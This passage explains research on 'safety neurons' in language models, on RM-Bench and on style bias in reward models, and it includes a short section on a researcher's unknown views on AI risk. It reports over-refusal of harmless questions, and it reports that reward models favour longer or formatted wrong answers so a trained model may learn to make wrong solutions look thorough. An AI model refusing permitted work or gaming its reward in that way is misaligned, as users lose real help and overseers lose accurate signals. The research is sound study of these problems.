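Here *N* is the number of tokens in the answers. Suppose an answer has two tokens. A neuron whose activation changes by 0.6 on the first token and 0.8 on the second scores 0.71, while a neuron whose activation changes by 0.1 on both tokens scores 0.1. The neurons with the highest scores became the candidates.

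A large change does not prove that a neuron matters, since it could be a side effect of changes elsewhere. The team therefore copied activations from the safety-trained model into the original one as it wrote an answer:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and save the candidate neurons' activations.
2. Run the original model on the same text, but replace those neurons' activations with the saved ones.
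3. Add the next token that the original model produces to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete.

A separate model then gave each answer a harm score, with lower scores for safer answers. Suppose the original model averages 10, the safety-trained model −10, and the original model with copied activations −8. Copying the activations then closes 18 points of the 20-point gap, restoring 90% of the safety performance.

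### How much of the safety the neurons explain

According to Chen and colleagues, copying the activations of about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of the safety performance without affecting general ability. Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, an unsigned summary of the conference paper, breaks the result down by model and by test. Each test is a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers:

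| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 101% | 101% | 76% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | 96% | 84% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83% | 81% | 68% | 83% |

A figure above 100% means that the model with copied activations was slightly safer than the safety-trained one. The sixteen results average 83%, and only three exceed 90%. If the summary is accurate, "over 90%" describes the best cases and "about four-fifths" better describes the whole set, which is still a large effect for one neuron in twenty.

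Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect, which supports the finding. The team also repeated the training five times from different random starting points. The resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of a single training run.

The role of these neurons is less clear. The researchers checked which words and symbols each neuron's pattern made more likely, and found conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food, but nothing obviously related to harm. So safety training does more than suppress a list of offensive words, but the researchers do not explain how the neurons produce a refusal.

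The experiments also used models that are small by current standards. The light training method made the comparison possible, but developers often adjust all of a model's parameters, which might spread safety differently within the model. The repair requires a safety-trained copy to take activations from, so it can't make a model safe from scratch.

### Why safety training can make a model less helpful

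Safety training sometimes makes a model less useful, for example by leading it to refuse harmless questions. Researchers call this the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues looked for its cause by repeating their search on models trained for other goals, including helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information from text.

The neurons that changed most in safety training were largely the same ones that changed most in helpfulness training. The overlap with neurons for reasoning and information extraction was much smaller. The team then took about 15,000 neurons that safety and helpfulness shared and copied their activations from one model to the other.

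In Llama 2, copying activations from the helpful model into the safe model raised the safe model's helpfulness score by 8 to 9 points, depending on the version of the paper, but also raised its harm score by 7 to 10. Copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer but less helpful. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that helpfulness and safety compete for the same neurons in these models, but it does not show that they have to. Some of the conflict may come from the training examples, because the helpfulness data favors full answers and the safety data favors caution. Training on both kinds of data together might produce activations that serve both goals better.

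### Predicting harmful answers

Many safety filters check an answer after the model has written it. Chen and colleagues tested whether safety neurons could be used to detect harmful answers earlier. They recorded the neurons' activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the answer would be harmful.

The team trained the classifier on 1,500 examples from one collection of prompts. Its average accuracy on other collections was 76% in one version of the paper and 79% in another. When the team used a classifier of this kind to block answers, the remaining answers were safer, even for models that already had safety training.

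This accuracy is too low for the classifier to work alone. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests would lead to harmful answers, and the classifier is right 76% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests. It would miss 24 harmful requests and block 2,376 harmless ones. It could be more useful as a fast first check that sends suspicious requests to a slower, more accurate filter.

### Later work on safety neurons

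Other researchers have also found small groups of neurons that matter for safety, but they don't all define them the same way. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put these neurons at less than 1% of a model's parameters and located most of them in the attention layers, which carry information between words. Chen and colleagues did not search those layers, so the 5% figure depends partly on where and how they looked.

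Zhao et al. cut the harm score of a Llama 3 model from 65.5 to 2.0 by adjusting only the neurons they had selected. But when Chen and colleagues tested this selection method in their copying experiment, it restored little of the safety performance. The neurons that are good targets for further training may not be the ones that carry the effect of earlier training.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, help explain how safety neurons work. They report that in six models, some attention units respond to harmful words in the request, safety neurons then strengthen and stabilise that signal, and other attention units turn it into a refusal. Strengthening all three parts raised the share of safe answers under one type of attack from 43.2% to 69.7%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.7 percentage points.

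Safety and helpfulness may share fewer neurons than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, studied models that process both images and text, in ten languages. They excluded from their set of safety neurons any that were also highly active on harmless inputs. Disabling the remaining safety neurons made one model much less safe but affected its mathematics score no more than disabling random neurons did. Some neurons therefore seem fairly specific to safety, although this method would miss any that safety and helpfulness share.

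In 2026, Jiao, Liu and colleagues extended the idea of an early warning in *LLM Safety From Within*. They built a detector called SIREN that combines signals from safety neurons in many layers. It outperformed existing filters, which use only the model's last layer. They chose the neurons whose activity best predicted harmful content, so the result supports using these neurons for detection more than it supports any causal claim about them.

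### What reward models do

A reward model is a model that scores answers, used to train a language model towards the answers that people prefer. It takes a question and an answer and produces a single number, *R*. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one, and adjust the model to reduce the penalty

$$L = -\log \sigma(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})$$

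where σ is the same function as in KEPLER. The penalty is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores, including any that score highly for the wrong reasons.

Length is one such reason. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a figure that people choose the longer answer in 56–63% of the pairs in public datasets. Longer answers are often better because they contain more information, but a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

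*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. It illustrates superposition, the idea that a quantum system can be in several states at once. One reward model scored a short correct answer at 4.48, and the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", a different quantum effect, at 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored highest, at 4.66.

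### How RM-Bench works

RM-Bench tests for this problem with about 1,300 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. For safety questions, "correct" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

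Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives a 3 × 3 grid. The grid below uses the three real scores from the cat example and three invented ones (4.68, 4.70 and 4.90). Each cell shows which answer scores higher:

| | Wrong, short (4.47) | Wrong, detailed (4.66) | Wrong, formatted (4.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short (4.48)** | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Correct, detailed (4.70)** | Correct | Correct | Correct |
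| **Correct, formatted (4.90)** | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The grid produces three scores:

- **Easy** covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. The correct answer wins all three, so the score is 100%.
- **Normal** covers the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. The score is again 100%.
- **Hard** covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The correct answer wins only one, so the score is 33%.

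The overall score for this question is 78%, which hides the problem. The gap between easy and hard reveals it.

The language model GPT-4o wrote both answers to most questions, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising which model wrote better. But for harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and a different model without safety restrictions wrote the harmful answers. This difference may have made the safety questions easier, and reward models did score much higher on them than on the rest.

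### What the group found

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Random guessing would get 50%. These are four of the twenty best:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

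The model with the best overall score did slightly worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, and thirteen of the top twenty models scored below 50% on them. The problem was worst in mathematics and code, where the Skywork model scored 28.4% and 30.7% on the hard comparisons. A language model trained with scores from such models could learn to make wrong solutions look thorough.

The hard score is not enough by itself. SOLAR, for example, did better when the correct answer was the plainer one, so it may have been biased towards plain answers. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three measures.

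The group also compared two ways of making a reward model from the same data. One is to train a model to score answers. The other is to train a language model directly on people's preferences and then measure how much more likely that training has made each answer. The second method did better on all four datasets, by two to five percentage points.

A benchmark for reward models is most useful if it predicts how well they train language models. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the trained models' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, and found a correlation of 0.55. The correlation for RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, was 0.21. "Promising" would be a more accurate description of the RM-Bench result than the abstract's "strong", because it came from only four reward models and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The researchers also used hard scores for mathematics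 and safety but normal scores for code, because code answers tend to share one style. This choice may have raised the correlation.

The paper was a collaboration led by its first author, Yantao Liu of Fudan University in Shanghai, although its code is on the Knowledge Engineering Group's page. Zijun Yao of Tsinghua, who also worked on the safety neurons study, was the second author, and Hou and Li were the last two.

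### Reward models since RM-Bench

Li's group then looked for ways to make reward models more reliable. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combines a reward model's score with separate checks on whether an answer is factually correct and follows the user's instructions. In principle, a polished answer with a factual mistake would then lose marks even if the reward model scored it highly for its style.

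Other researchers now use RM-Bench to measure attempts to remove style bias. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training example affected a reward model's performance on the benchmark, gave helpful examples more weight, and trained the model again:

| Version of the reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
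| Reweighted by difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

The original version shows the same bias that Liu and colleagues found in 2024. Reweighting by difficulty raised the hard score by 14 points but lowered the easy score by the same amount, so the model became less sensitive to style but no better overall at recognising correct answers. Reweighting by subject as well gave a small overall improvement on RM-Bench, but the model's score on a separate test, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points. RewardBench 2 is the better guide to whether the improvement carries over, because the method uses RM-Bench to choose the weights.

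More data can help too. Wang and colleagues report that a 2026 family of reward models, trained on 26 million selected pairs of answers, resisted style bias best on RM-Bench. The near-random scores that Liu and colleagues found on hard cases therefore apply to the reward models of 2024, and the best current ones do better.

### Li's public statements on AI risk

Li's views on AI risk and government regulation of AI are unclear. She may have discussed these subjects in Chinese-language talks or interviews, but no such statement is documented well enough to report here. Her views cannot be inferred from her papers, since a researcher can study safety neurons or reward models while holding almost any view of how dangerous AI will become.

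Statements by her colleagues and her company are not evidence of her views either. Jie Tang has called self-improving AI a critical path to human-level AI and has warned that it creates new risks for human oversight (Levi Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by AI developers, at the 2024 Seoul summit. As a director and shareholder of Zhipu, Juanzi Li has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI, which is relevant when weighing anything she says on the subject.
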